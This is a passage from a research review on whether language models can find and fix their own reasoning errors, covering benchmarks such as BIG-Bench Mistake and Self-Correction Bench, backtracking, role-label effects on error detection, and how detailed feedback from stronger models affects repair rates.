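Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, tested locating and repairing separately. Their dataset, BIG-Bench Mistake, contains 2,186 step-by-step solutions that Google's PaLM 2 wrote for five kinds of puzzle. In one solution, PaLM 2 had to put four words in alphabetical order and dropped "hypochlorite" at the fourth step. At least three people marked the first faulty step in each solution, and they agreed almost perfectly. (For the bracket puzzles, a program did most of the marking.)

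GPT-4, the best of five models, identified the exact step containing the mistake, or correctly reported that there was none, in 52.9 percent of cases when it judged the steps one at a time and in 39.8 percent when it read the whole solution at once. Judging each step separately also produced more false alarms on error-free solutions, probably because each extra question gives a model another chance to report a mistake.

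Reasoning models, which are usually trained with reinforcement learning to write long working before they answer, do much better. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026), von Recum, Girrbach and Akata gave them the same puzzles. The table compares two of these models, Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus and OpenAI's o3, with GPT-4.

| Puzzle | GPT-4, whole solution | GPT-4, best of three prompts | Phi-4-reasoning-plus (14B) | o3 |
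|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting words | 35.0% | 44.3% | 59.2% | 64.3% |
| Tracking swapped objects | 62.3% | 90.7% | 92.0% | 92.0% |
| Logical deduction | 40.7% | 67.7% | 65.6% | 82.7% |
| Multistep arithmetic | 44.0% | 44.0% | 91.4% | 91.0% |
| Closing nested brackets | 17.1% | 44.3% | 56.5% | 88.7% |

von Recum and colleagues compare the new models with GPT-4's whole-solution scores, which exaggerates the progress on some puzzles. On swapped objects, GPT-4 had already reached 90.7 percent when Tyen and colleagues let it reason in writing about each step. Picking its best prompt for each puzzle flatters GPT-4 a little, but o3 is still far ahead on arithmetic and brackets. The 2023 finding that models can't find reasoning errors no longer holds for puzzles like these.

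Outside such puzzles, locating errors is harder. In *LSR-Ben*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 3,595 solutions to science and logic questions from 15 models and had people mark the first error in each, if there was one. They scored models by the harmonic mean of their accuracy on flawed and on sound solutions, so a model can't score well by always finding fault or never finding any. With extended reasoning, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 80.1 on an existing mathematics test but averaged 58.9 on the new questions. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 84.4 and 64.4. Some of the gap may come from uncertain labels, because the annotators still split two to one on roughly a fifth of the solutions.

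With extended reasoning off, GPT-5.5 identified the exact step where the first error occurred in only 40 percent of the flawed solutions. It chose an earlier, sound step in 42 percent and missed the first error in 18 percent. Choosing too early a step does less harm than missing the error, because a model that restarts from the earlier step still discards the error instead of leaving it in place.

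A reader can know that an answer is wrong and still struggle to find the step that caused the error. If a model misreads a hall's 24 seats per row as 42, all its arithmetic may be correct, and only the total looks odd. *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (2026) prompts a model to look for the step that derailed the reasoning rather than the one where the failure becomes visible.

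The most recent study, *Heterogeneous Strategy Learning in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026), used GPT-6-Astra to mark errors in other models' failed solutions and write a replacement for each faulty step. GPT-6-Astra saw the problem but not the reference answer. A second model, GPT-6.1-Sol, audited 48 of the marked errors, confirmed that 42 were real and accepted the repairs for 33 of those 42. GPT-6-Astra saw only failed solutions, so the audit does not measure how often it would mark errors in correct ones. The audit also does not measure how many errors GPT-6-Astra missed.

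### Repairing from a known location

To test repair alone, Tyen and colleagues gave PaLM 2 the true location of the first mistake in its own solutions. In their method, called backtracking, software deletes the faulty step and everything after it. The model rewrites that step, with some randomness, up to eight times until it differs from the original, then finishes the solution from there. The method involves no criticism. As a control, they repeated the procedure from randomly chosen locations.

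The changes they report are the rates *b* and *h*, so for each pair, the procedure helps when accuracy is below the break-even value, *b*/(*b* + *h*).

| Puzzle | *b*, true location | *h*, true location | Break-even | *b*, random location | *h*, random location | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting words | 23.5% | 11.1% | 68% | 11.8% | 15.6% | 43% |
| Tracking swapped objects | 43.9% | 6.7% | 87% | 20.4% | 6.7% | 75% |
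| Logical deduction | 36.9% | 11.4% | 76% | 21.6% | 13.3% | 62% |
| Multistep arithmetic | 18.0% | 0.0% | 100% | 10.6% | 8.9% | 54% |
| Closing nested brackets | 18.1% | 6.8% | 73% | 5.2% | 15.9% | 25% |

Knowing the error's location raised the repair rate on every puzzle, but never to half of the wrong answers. A random restart achieved between a quarter and three-fifths as much. "Can correct them" is therefore a generous summary. The rates at which right answers became wrong are also rough, since most are based on about 45 right answers per puzzle.

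The label that gives a mistake's true location also shows whether the solution contains a mistake at all. The software left solutions without mistakes unchanged, so right answers were at risk only when PaLM 2 had reached them through faulty reasoning. The label therefore protected most right answers, as an answer key would.

Tyen and colleagues also simulated imperfect locators and concluded that backtracking becomes worthwhile when the locator is right roughly 60 to 70 percent of the time. Overall, neither GPT-4 nor a small classifier they trained to locate mistakes was that accurate, though the classifier did better than the much larger PaLM 2 on four of the five puzzles. On the same solutions, o3 scores above that range on four puzzles and within it on word sorting. Using o3 to locate mistakes for backtracking could therefore plausibly work, but high location scores alone don't show that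 answers would improve.

Reasoning models can also abandon a bad step without software deleting it. Von Recum and colleagues took correct reasoning on logic problems, cut it off about a third of the way through, added a wrong step written by another model, and let the original model continue. They did this up to five times, with one paragraph of the model's own reasoning between insertions. After five wrong steps, QwQ-32B still answered correctly 99.1 percent of the time. A model with 1.5 billion parameters answered correctly 63.4 percent of the time after one wrong step and 45.6 percent after five.

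The models often recovered after phrases such as "Wait, no". When the researchers instead paraphrased a model's correct reasoning, which reduced these expressions of doubt, accuracy fell. The test used only problems that every model had already solved, so it shows that models can recover from a planted error on problems they can solve, but not that they would catch their own errors on harder ones.

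### Models that locate their own errors

*Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model could locate its own errors. Eight open-weight models, with 3 to 120 billion parameters, wrote their solutions one step at a time. When an answer was wrong, the model named the first faulty step, and software restarted the solution just before it. For comparison, the models also wrote ordinary continuous reasoning and had to quote the faulty passage.

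Three stronger models supplied the reference location of the first error in each solution. When the reasoning was divided into separate steps, 60 to 80 percent of restarts began before the first error, compared with 30 to 45 percent for continuous reasoning. Restarting from an error-free beginning made a right answer two to four times as likely. A model could always get an error-free beginning by marking its first step as the error, but the larger models' choices clustered around the reference step. The reference locations are uncertain because the three stronger models agreed exactly on only 51 percent of the solutions.

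These results seem to conflict with *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, where two of three models corrected fewer errors when they generated their own hints about the error's location. One difference is that Samanta and colleagues removed the suspect text after locating it, so the model couldn't copy its error again.

The method produced gains of 20 to 40 percent when it used an answer key to decide when to stop, though part of that gain comes from the key itself. Without the key, the models judged their own answers and flagged 68 percent of the wrong ones and 33 percent of the right ones. The procedure then corrected 6.2 percent of wrong answers but made 10.9 percent of right answers wrong, so it raises accuracy only if the initial accuracy is below about 36 percent.

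Having each model check its answer nine times did not help, because the extra checks moved the threshold for objecting without making the models much better at telling right answers from wrong ones. When one objection out of nine was enough to trigger a revision, the models caught 95 percent of wrong answers but accepted only 31 percent of right ones. When all nine checks had to object, they accepted 95 percent of right answers but caught only 35 percent of wrong ones. The break-even accuracy stayed between about 27 and 37 percent under every rule.

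Samanta and colleagues improved the procedure by restoring the model's first answer in the two cases that did the most damage: when the model judged its answer wrong but couldn't find a faulty step, and when it reached the limit on rounds without approving any answer. The procedure then fixed more answers than it broke. It beat Self-Refine for every model except the smallest, although the main comparison leaves out majority voting.

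### When checking is easier than solving

If noticing an error is the weak step, self-correction should work best where a model can check an answer with a simple routine. Logical satisfiability is the standard example. The task is to set several variables to true or false so that all the conditions in a list, called clauses, hold. A clause holds if at least one of its parts is true.

Take three variables, *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₃, and four clauses. Suppose a model proposes true, false, true (T, F, T).

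| Clause | T, F, T (proposed) | F, F, T | T, T, T | T, F, F | F, T, F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *x*₁ or *x*₂ | holds | **fails** | holds | holds | holds |
| not *x*₁, or *x*₃ | holds | holds | holds | **fails** | holds |
| not *x*₂, or not *x*₃ | holds | holds | **fails** | holds | holds |
| not *x*₁, or *x*₂, or not *x*₃ | **fails** | holds | holds | holds | holds |

One pass down the list shows that the proposal is wrong and which clause it breaks. Repair is harder because changing any single variable fixes the fourth clause but breaks another, as the middle columns show. The only solution changes all three variables.

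A solver can find the satisfying assignment by trying a value and following the consequences. If *x*₁ is true, the second clause makes *x*₃ true, the third then makes *x*₂ false, and the fourth fails. So *x*₁ must be false, which makes *x*₂ true and *x*₃ false. Three variables have only eight possible assignments, but 20 have more than a million. Good solvers avoid trying them all, but no one knows a method that is fast on every such problem. Checking a proposed assignment always takes just one pass through the clauses.

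*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* tested reflection on 234 satisfiability problems. Elroy Stav, Dvir Berlowitz and two colleagues ran five models: Mistral Large, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek V3.1, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and a Gemini Pro model. Each model proposed an assignment, then received the problem and its own answer with an instruction to check every clause and correct any errors. Scores rose for all five models, from 34.6 to 65.0 percent for Mistral Large and from 97 to 100 percent for Gemini Pro. No model changed a right answer to a wrong one on more than 2.1 percent of the 234 problems.

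The study had no resampling baseline, but its scores allow a rough estimate of one. If a second independent attempt had the same chance of success as the first, and a perfect checker chose between the two, Mistral Large could reach at most 57.3 percent. It scored 65.0 percent, so resampling alone can't explain its whole gain. Claude, DeepSeek and Flash Lite scored slightly below their own limits, so they may have done little more than recognize a failed assignment and try again, though recognizing the failure still requires real checking.

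The second prompt may still account for some of the improvement, because it included an instruction to work through the clauses one by one and the first prompt didn't. A fairer control would give the models that instruction on a fresh attempt. A short program can check an assignment without error, so satisfiability is better as a test of the theory than as a practical use for self-correction.

The researchers also used two much broader tests: BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a collection of 23 reasoning tasks, and Humanity's Last Exam, which contains expert-level academic questions. Both tests were run with a separate criticism step between the first answer and the revision. Reflection raised average scores on both, but individual models changed their answers from right to wrong on up to 13 percent of all items. Three word games had no answer for the model to check. In one of them, Codenames, where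 a player gives one-word clues to a partner, Claude Haiku changed 99 percent of its clues when asked to reconsider, and its score fell.

To find out which kinds of tasks gained from reflection, the researchers had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 rate each of the 23 reasoning tasks on how easily someone could verify an answer and how much reasoning the task required. They then compared the ratings with the average gain.

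| Task | Verifiability (1–100) | Reasoning (1–100) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra puzzles (logic grids) | 36 | 97 | +16.2 |
| Web of lies (who is truthful) | 62 | 89 | +13.4 |
| Object counting | 70 | 34 | +10.1 |
| Closing nested brackets | 83 | 66 | +3.1 |
| Geometric shapes | 32 | 90 | −2.1 |
| Movie recommendation | 8 | 12 | −4.3 |

Across all 23 tasks, the gain had a rank correlation of 0.65 with the verifiability rating and 0.54 with the reasoning rating, where 1 would mean that the two orderings matched exactly. Starting accuracy had almost no correlation with the gain, so the ratings weren't just proxies for difficulty.

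The pattern is real but has exceptions. Brackets had the highest verifiability rating but gained little, while zebra puzzles gained the most despite a fairly low rating. Averaging over models also makes correlations look stronger, and for individual models the correlation with verifiability ranged from 0.13 to 0.68. The ratings came from two language models, which agreed closely but may make the same errors in judging what is easy to check.

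Differences between the prompts might explain the link with reasoning. For the open-ended questions, the first prompt was an instruction to act as a "precise short-answer engine" and give the exact string or number, while the criticism and revision prompts left more room to work through the problem. Tasks that need a lot of reasoning would benefit most from that room, whether or not the model found any mistake.

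### Measuring the gap between generating and verifying

Researchers call a model's advantage at judging answers over producing them the generation-verification gap. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) gives a formal definition. Generation accuracy is the chance that a single answer from the model is right. Verification accuracy is the chance that an answer is right after a selection rule has picked it from *n* of the model's answers. The gap is positive when

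verification accuracy > generation accuracy.

Picking at random gives a gap of zero, so a positive gap means that the rule selects right answers more often than chance would.

The paper finds a positive gap on three test sets, but it selects answers by majority vote, which doesn't involve reading any of them. By this definition, a model can have a positive gap without verifying anything. The result shows that a model's samples together contain more information than any one of them. How well a model can judge a single answer is more relevant to self-correction, and Samanta and colleagues measured this with their counts of flagged answers.

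A gap between verifying and generating answers is less obvious for facts than for logic puzzles, because checking a claimed birthplace from memory takes much the same knowledge as naming it. *The Future of Facts* (2026) describes an earlier study that found no gap for the model Qwen-2 on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, and another that found tasks on which models generated better than they verified. It argues that neither result rules out a gap for facts, because the first can arise when the facts are already well covered and the second came from a different class of task.

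### Open-ended and multiple-choice answers

The form of the answer may also affect whether a model revises it. Rahmani, Krishna and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Correcting Large Language Models*, asked six models the same questions with and without answer options. One set of questions was about what an ambiguous pronoun refers to, and the other invited common misconceptions. The models ranged from one with 1.7 billion parameters to Gemini 2.0 Flash, and each had up to five rounds to review its earlier responses.

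The models often changed their open-ended answers. Most of the improvement came in the first one or two rounds, and in later rounds they increasingly replaced right answers with wrong ones. They changed multiple-choice answers much less in either direction, so they kept their right answers but seldom corrected a wrong first choice. Accuracy in both formats changed little after the first couple of rounds.

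Rahmani and colleagues attribute the difference to drift, in which repeated rewriting moves an answer away from the question, and inertia, in which an option that starts with a low probability rarely becomes the most probable one. The difference may also come from the scoring, because a program matched the multiple-choice answers to the key while language models judged the open-ended ones. If a judge accepts one wording of an answer and rejects another, some apparent changes between right and wrong are only changes in wording.

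Other experiments contradict the idea that answer options make a model's answers stable. GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test, fell by half after one round of reflection. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, all five models changed their answers from right to wrong on a larger share of items in the multiple-choice reasoning tasks than in the open-ended ones, and four of the five gained less overall. However, the two groups contain different tasks, and the short-answer prompt probably inflated the open-ended gains. Rahmani and colleagues' comparison is cleaner because they kept the questions the same, but their reflection prompt only asked the models to review their previous responses. A prompt that presses a model to find problems can evidently make it change a multiple-choice answer too.

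## Why models miss in their own text errors they catch in other text

A model may leave an error in its own answer because it lacks the knowledge to recognize the error, or because it has the knowledge but fails to apply it to its own text. In the second case, an outside reviewer could appear to help without adding anything, because the answer is now presented to the model as someone else's. Researchers separate the two explanations by showing the model the same error and changing only who appears to have written it.

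### How a chat records who wrote what

Each time a model replies in a chat, it receives the whole conversation as one sequence of tokens. A chat template puts special markers around every message, and the opening marker names a role. The usual roles are system (instructions from whoever built the application), user (the person or program asking), assistant (the model itself) and tool (results from something the model called, such as a calculator). Many applications also keep notes for the model, called memory, and can insert them as a labeled block inside a system message.

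Model families implement these roles differently. Google's Gemma-3 has markers only for the user and the model, so its template turns a system message into a user message and drops a tool message.

The role marker is the model's main evidence of who wrote a message, so an experimenter can make any text look like the model's own. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, put the same messages in the assistant, user and system roles and asked 25 open-weight models who had written them. Qwen3.8-27B attributed a message to itself with a probability of 0.77 in the assistant role and at most 0.07 in either of the other roles. Only seven of the 25 models recognized their own messages in this way.

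### One error in two places

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) compared how models handle a wrong answer when it appears in the user's message, after the question, and when it is planted at the start of the model's own turn for the model to continue. In one example, the question was "What is the answer of 1 + 1?" and the wrong answer was "The answer is 3". When those words were planted in its own turn, one model ended the turn without correcting the error. When they came from the user, it replied that the answer was 2.

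The benchmark has 286 trivial questions of this kind, 1,313 GSM8K solutions into which GPT-4.1 inserted a mistake, and 448 solutions to harder mathematics problems containing mistakes that a language model really made. Tsui summarizes the results with a ratio called the blind spot:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's own turn) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message).

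Suppose a model reaches the right answer on 80 percent of questions when the error is in the user's message, and on 28 percent when the error is in its own turn. Its blind spot is 1 − 28/80, or 65 percent. A model with accuracies of 10 percent and 3.5 percent would have the same blind spot, so the blind spot has to be read together with the two accuracies.

The blind spot averaged 64.5 percent across 14 open-weight models that don't write long reasoning before answering. The table shows their average accuracy, including in two conditions where Tsui added a single word after the error in the model's own turn.

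| Test | Error in user's message | Error in own turn | Own turn, then "Wait" | Own turn, then "However" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% | 89.7% |
| GSM8K with planted errors | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% | 60.2% |
| Harder mathematics | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% | 43.8% |

The models varied widely around these averages. On the trivial questions, Llama-4-Scout recovered from 97.6 percent of the errors in its own turn, while Qwen3-14B with its reasoning mode off recovered from 0.4 percent. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 had an average blind spot of 41.4 percent.

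The two conditions differ in the error's position in the conversation as well as its authorship. A model is expected to reply to a user's message, but it can stop after a finished answer in its own turn, without a prompt to check it. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate role from position, so the size of the measured effect may partly reflect position.

A model can often reject an error planted in its own earlier turn once a new message gives it the chance. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025), Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues asked a model which of two numbers was even, replaced the answer in its turn with the wrong one, and then told it that it could change its answer. It did so 74.5 percent of the time. In some of these trials, the follow-up message also contained advice from a fictional second model, so the invitation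 alone may not account for the whole figure.

### Activating the correction

Adding "Wait" reduced the average blind spot by 89.3 percent, to about 7 percent. Tsui chose the word because reasoning models often write it themselves. The reasoning model QwQ-32B began 72.5 percent of its continuations with "Wait" after a planted error in a GSM8K solution. The word contains no information about the right answer, so the models that recovered must already have been able to find that answer.

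Every item in the benchmark contains an error, however, so the test measures how often models correct errors but not how often they replace right answers with wrong ones. A word that prompts a model to reconsider whatever it has just written could also lead it to change correct answers, as the question "are you sure?" did in the FlipFlop experiment. Without a harmful revision rate, we can't conclude that adding "Wait" to every answer would raise accuracy.

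Tsui traces the blind spot to the examples that developers use to train models to follow instructions. In five ordinary collections of such examples, at least three-quarters of the answers contained no correction words such as "Wait", "However" or "Hold on". In two large collections of text written by reasoning models, the median answer contained 30 correction words in one and 170 in the other. People who write example answers usually polish them, so models trained on those answers get few examples of a writer making a mistake and then fixing it.

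To test this explanation, Tsui trained Llama-3.1-8B further on 5,306 reasoning traces that included corrections. Its average blind spot fell by 76.0 percent, from about 90 to 22 percent. More than 98 percent of the traces came from outside mathematics, so the improvement is unlikely to have come from learning more mathematics.

Part of the reduction comes from the ratio's denominator, Llama's accuracy on errors in the user's message, which fell after the training from 79.7 to 67.8 percent on the trivial questions and from 65.2 to 55.6 percent on GSM8K. But most of the improvement was real, since its accuracy on GSM8K errors in its own turn rose from 1.9 to 36.3 percent. Reinforcement learning can also teach a model to correct itself by rewarding it for the answers it reaches.

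Tsui then looked for the effect inside two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. As a model processes a token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, written *h* below, which the later layers use. Tsui recorded these numbers at the last token of each error, once with the error in the model's own turn and once with it in the user's message, and averaged the difference:

*d* = average of (*h*ₒwₙ − *h*ᵤₛₑᵣ).

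The result, *d*, is the conversational-role direction. Subtracting a multiple of *d* while the model processes an error in its own turn makes the model's internal state more like its state when a user has made the error. This kind of intervention, called steering, leaves the text unchanged.

When Tsui subtracted three times *d* at the thirteenth layer, Llama's accuracy on GSM8K errors in its own turn rose from 1.9 to 25.8 percent. Steering by the same amount in a random direction left it at 1.9 percent. Qwen's accuracy rose from 19.0 to 31.4 percent. The direction therefore has a causal effect, but subtracting it at this strength closed only 38 percent of the gap between the two conditions for Llama and 18 percent for Qwen. Stronger steering raised Qwen's accuracy to 60.8 percent, but equally strong steering in the opposite direction also raised it, to 27.6 percent.

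A direction calculated from GSM8K also worked on Llama's other two tests, so it isn't specific to one kind of question. Qwen's blind spot on the trivial questions was too small to show a clear effect. Adding "Wait" barely moved either model along the direction, so the word must work mainly through some other mechanism.

Both steered models are small, and the result may not extend to other families. Li and colleagues found that only 13 of their 25 models had internal representations that clearly distinguished a message in the assistant role from the same message in the other two roles. They tested authorship recognition rather than error correction, but their result suggests that many models encode the role differently or more weakly.

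### Errors the models made themselves

Correction rates are much lower for errors that occurred naturally. Tsui took wrong answers that three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters had given on existing benchmarks, and showed each model its own errors in a user message. The models reached the right answer in only 4.3 to 10.8 percent of cases.

| Model | Source of its errors | Errors | Corrected when shown as the user's |
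|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | Mathematics (ProcessBench) | 198 | 6.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics (ProcessBench) | 172 | 6.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Mathematics (ProcessBench) | 274 | 9.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Facts (RewardBench 2) | 76 | 5.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Facts (RewardBench 2) | 130 | 10.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Mathematics (RewardBench 2) | 138 | 4.3% |

Llama-3.1-8B corrected 65.2 percent of the planted GSM8K errors when they came from the user, but only 9.9 percent of the natural errors. Some of the difference comes from harder problems, since many of the natural errors were on olympiad-level mathematics. However, leaving out the two hardest sources raises the rate for natural errors only to 12.4 percent.

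A larger reason is a selection effect. A planted error is often a slip in a problem the model could have solved, while an error in the model's own text is one it has already failed to avoid. A model that consistently gives Sydney as the capital of Australia will probably accept that answer from a user too.

The same selection is why planted errors are useful for isolating the effect of role. A model's accuracy on its own uncorrected errors is zero by definition, so testing only those errors would always give a blind-spot ratio of 100 percent. With a planted error, the model may make the correction in either condition, so any difference in accuracy comes from how the error is presented. But planted errors exclude many of the errors that the model doesn't know how to fix, and those may be most of the errors it makes in practice.

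Tsui treats the 4.3 to 10.8 percent as a lower bound on the errors the models knew enough to catch. The range is a less certain measure of how much the change of role helped, because the models might have reached some of those right answers on any second attempt, and the experiment had no resampling control.

An older experiment found much higher rates of recognition. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 yes/no questions, such as whether 9,677 is prime. GPT-4 wrongly answered no and justified its answer by claiming that 13 × 745 = 9,677. In a new session, it correctly said that 13 does not divide 9,677. When asked about their own false claims in new sessions, ChatGPT rejected 67 percent of them and GPT-4 rejected 87 percent.

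These rates are higher partly because the new question was specifically about the false claim, so the models didn't have to find it. Zhang and colleagues also chose questions whose false justifications would be easy to check. They tested the models only on claims from wrong answers, so the figures don't measure how often the models would have rejected true ones.

They attribute the original mistakes to the models committing to an answer too early. The models nearly always began with "yes" or "no", then wrote an explanation to fit. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, found that errors also tended to follow errors in long factual answers from newer models. A claim was more likely to be false if the one before it was false, by a factor of 1.08 in the smallest Qwen3 model tested and 1.71 in one with 8 billion parameters. The larger model still made fewer false claims overall.

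Planting text in a model's turn may also fail to reproduce the full effect of the model having written it. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, found that models rated their own code patches as more correct when the patches appeared in an earlier assistant turn than when they appeared in a user's message in a new conversation. The difference was much smaller for patches written by other models. Planted errors could therefore understate a model's bias toward its own text, even while they overstate how many errors it could fix.

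### Relabeling a false claim

The Self-Correction Bench compares a continuation with a reply. In *The Self-Correction Illusion* (June 2026), Chen, Su and colleagues came closer to changing only the label, because they instructed every model to look for errors.

They let a model work through a problem, then inserted a false claim such as "5 × 16 = 96" into its thoughts. If the model continued without objecting, they kept the problem. They then told the model to audit its reasoning, name any wrong intermediate result and correct it before giving the final answer. In the baseline condition, the false claim appeared only in the model's own thoughts. In the other conditions, an exact copy also appeared just before the instruction, as a user's message, a calculator's result or a note in memory. In one further condition, they added "Wait," before the user's copy.

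The study tested nine models in 12 combinations of model and task, with 30 problems in each. In 10 of these settings, at least one label significantly raised the share of replies that explicitly rejected the claim, and the most effective label raised it by 23 to 93 percentage points. In the other two, the models had already rejected 67 and 77 percent of the claims at baseline. Picking the best of four labels afterwards somewhat inflates the gains, but nine settings still showed a significant effect after correction for multiple tests.

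Chen and colleagues counted a correction only when the reply identified the claim as wrong. For two models on arithmetic problems, they also reported whether the reply reached the right answer.

| Where the copy of the claim appeared | Qwen2.5-72B, claim rejected | Qwen2.5-72B, final answer right | Llama-3.3-70B, claim rejected | Llama-3.3-70B, final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No copy (own thoughts only) | 16.7% | 76.7% | 0.0% | 70.0% |
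| User's message | 43.3% | 86.7% | 60.0% | 80.0% |
| Calculator's result | 43.3% | 76.7% | 3.3% | 86.7% |
| Note in memory | 70.0% | 80.0% | 86.7% | 56.7% |

Llama never rejected the claim in the baseline condition, but it still gave the right final answer 70 percent of the time because it recalculated the result without mentioning the mistake. With the claim in memory, it rejected 86.7 percent of the claims, but its final answers were right less often. None of the changes in final accuracy was statistically significant, and with only 30 problems the test could have missed a sizable gain or loss. Relabeling clearly made the models report the error, which would help someone who needs a record of mistakes, but these results are not good evidence that it made the answers more accurate.

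Repeating the claim doesn't explain the increase in rejections. When the researchers put the second copy inside Qwen's own thoughts instead of in memory, Qwen rejected only 23.3 percent of the claims. Warning Qwen that its previous thoughts might contain errors lowered the rejection rate to 3.3 percent.

The models responded to the meaning of the label as well as to the template's markers. Qwen rejected 40.0 percent of the claims when plain tags with no role surrounded the copy. It rejected 30.0 percent when the copy was in a system message labeled with a nonsense word, and 70.0 percent when that label was "memory". The system role therefore produced no measurable increase in rejections unless the label also described the claim as something stored.

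A separate test did find a large difference in final answers. The researchers inserted false claims into problems that Qwen had originally solved correctly. Qwen adopted about 83 percent of the claims placed in its own thoughts, but at most 3.3 percent of those that came from a user, a tool or memory. The 83 percent figure is hard to reconcile with the main experiment, in which Qwen usually reached the right answer despite a false claim in its thoughts. Qwen resisted false claims in memory much less when instructed to treat the memory as true and not verify it, adopting 70 percent of them instead of 3.3 percent.

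### How much of outside review is presentation

When a model revises a wrong answer after a second model reviews it, some of the benefit may come from what the reviewer knows and some from seeing the answer as text to judge. Three conditions would separate these effects: the model reviews its answer in its own turn, it reviews the same answer presented as someone else's, and it reads a message from the second model. The difference between the first two is the effect of presentation, and any further benefit in the third is the effect of new information.

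For planted errors, presenting the error as the user's can account for most of the benefit. In Tsui's averages, models made about two-thirds fewer corrections when the error moved from the user's message to their own turn. For natural errors, the three small models corrected only about a tenth or less of their mistakes when these were presented as a user's, and some of those corrections may have been due to chance.

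In Reitich's experiment, Mistral repaired at least 77 percent of its wrong answers after reading another model's worked solutions. The models and problems differ from Tsui's, but a change of label is very unlikely to produce a gain that large.

How an answer is presented also makes little difference when a model reviews both right and wrong answers. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* labeled models' own answers as another annotator's, and the models still mostly failed to improve.

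*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) comes closest to testing all three conditions. Song used 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts containing 150 planted errors, and scored reviews with F1, which combines the share of errors that a review finds with the share of its complaints that are justified. Reviews by the same model scored 27.1 percent in the original conversation and 28.6 percent in a new one, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The review in a new conversation did score higher than a second review in the original conversation, which scored 21.7 percent (Song, 2026, *Cross-Context Review*).

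Adding a review by a different model made a larger difference. Two reviews by the original model in new conversations found 42.7 percent of the planted errors, while one such review plus one by a different model found 56.7 percent. That combination was not significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the benefit may have come from using a more capable reviewer rather than from combining different ones. The records of the original model's reviews lack its raw output, so nobody can fully check those results.

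## What correct evidence from a stronger model adds

A stronger model's feedback can range from a statement that the weaker model's answer is wrong to a full solution. The less the feedback contains, the more the weaker model must work out itself. The following are possible messages to the model that calculated 18 × 24 as 422 and answered 385.

| Message | What the receiver must still do |
|---|---|
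| "385 is wrong." | Find the error and work out a better answer |
| "The product 422 is wrong." | Multiply again and redo the subtraction |
| "Multiply 18 by 20 and by 4, add the results, then subtract 37." | Carry out the steps correctly |
| "The answer is 395." | Decide whether to accept it |
| Full working that ends in 395 | Check the working, or copy the last line |

The order is not strict. "The answer is 395" states the result but provides no way to check it, so a receiver that can multiply may do better when told where the error is than when given only the answer.

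Correct messages can change which answers the receiver flags or how often it repairs the errors it flags. In the earlier equations, *b* = *dr* and *h* = *fs*, a reliable verdict means that the receiver flags every wrong answer (*d* = 1) and no right ones (*f* = 0). The harmful rate is then zero, and the beneficial rate equals the repair rate, *r*. The model in the earlier example repairs half of the errors it flags, with a beneficial rate of 35 percent and a harmful rate of 5 percent. If it starts at 80 percent accuracy and revises alone, it gains 3 points. With a reliable verdict it gains 10, if it repairs the newly flagged errors as often as the others. Anything the sender adds beyond the verdict can help only by raising *r*. An explanation that raised *r* from 50 to 80 percent would increase the gain to 16 points.

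### From a verdict to an instruction

In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) compared feedback at three levels of detail on planted errors. They took answers by OpenAI's o3 to 500 hard prompts, mostly about software, mathematics and logic, and had Gemini 3 Flash plant an error in each. One planted error removed the condition from a database command for deleting inactive accounts, so the command would have deleted every account. Gemini 3 Flash also wrote feedback in the style of a user, stating only that something was wrong, describing the problem, or explaining how to fix it. Then either Gemini 3 Flash or the much smaller Qwen3-8B revised the answer.

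The table gives the share of planted errors that each model fixed. The "leftover errors fixed" columns give the gain as a share of the errors that remained when the model revised without feedback.

| Feedback | Gemini 3 Flash | Leftover errors fixed | Qwen3-8B | Leftover errors fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | – | 49.2% | – |
| A problem exists | 89.7% | 25% | 59.5% | 20% |
| What the problem is | 92.8% | 47% | 65.9% | 33% |
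| How to fix it | 95.6% | 68% | 80.8% | 62% |

Qwen gained more points than Gemini at every level, but it also had almost four times as many errors left to fix. As a share of each model's remaining errors, Gemini gained slightly more at every level, so Qwen's larger point gains don't by themselves show that weaker models depend more on outside help. The two middle rows come from a sample of 400 answers, so small differences there mean little.

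For Gemini 3 Flash, the sender and receiver were the same model. The sender could help because it had inserted the error and so had information about where it was. A useful sender therefore needs information the receiver lacks, whether from being a stronger model or from another source.

Every answer in this test was wrong, so the test could not measure the harmful revision rate. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also tried 1,000 pieces of feedback from real conversations. The share of revisions that resolved the user's complaint rose from 70 to 89 percent for Gemini and from 26 to 53 percent for Qwen. These figures are much less certain, because the model that judged the revisions agreed well with people on the planted errors (a kappa of 0.81, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) but poorly on the real complaints (0.24). It also judged whether the revision did what the user asked, so a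 revision could count as a success even if the user was mistaken.

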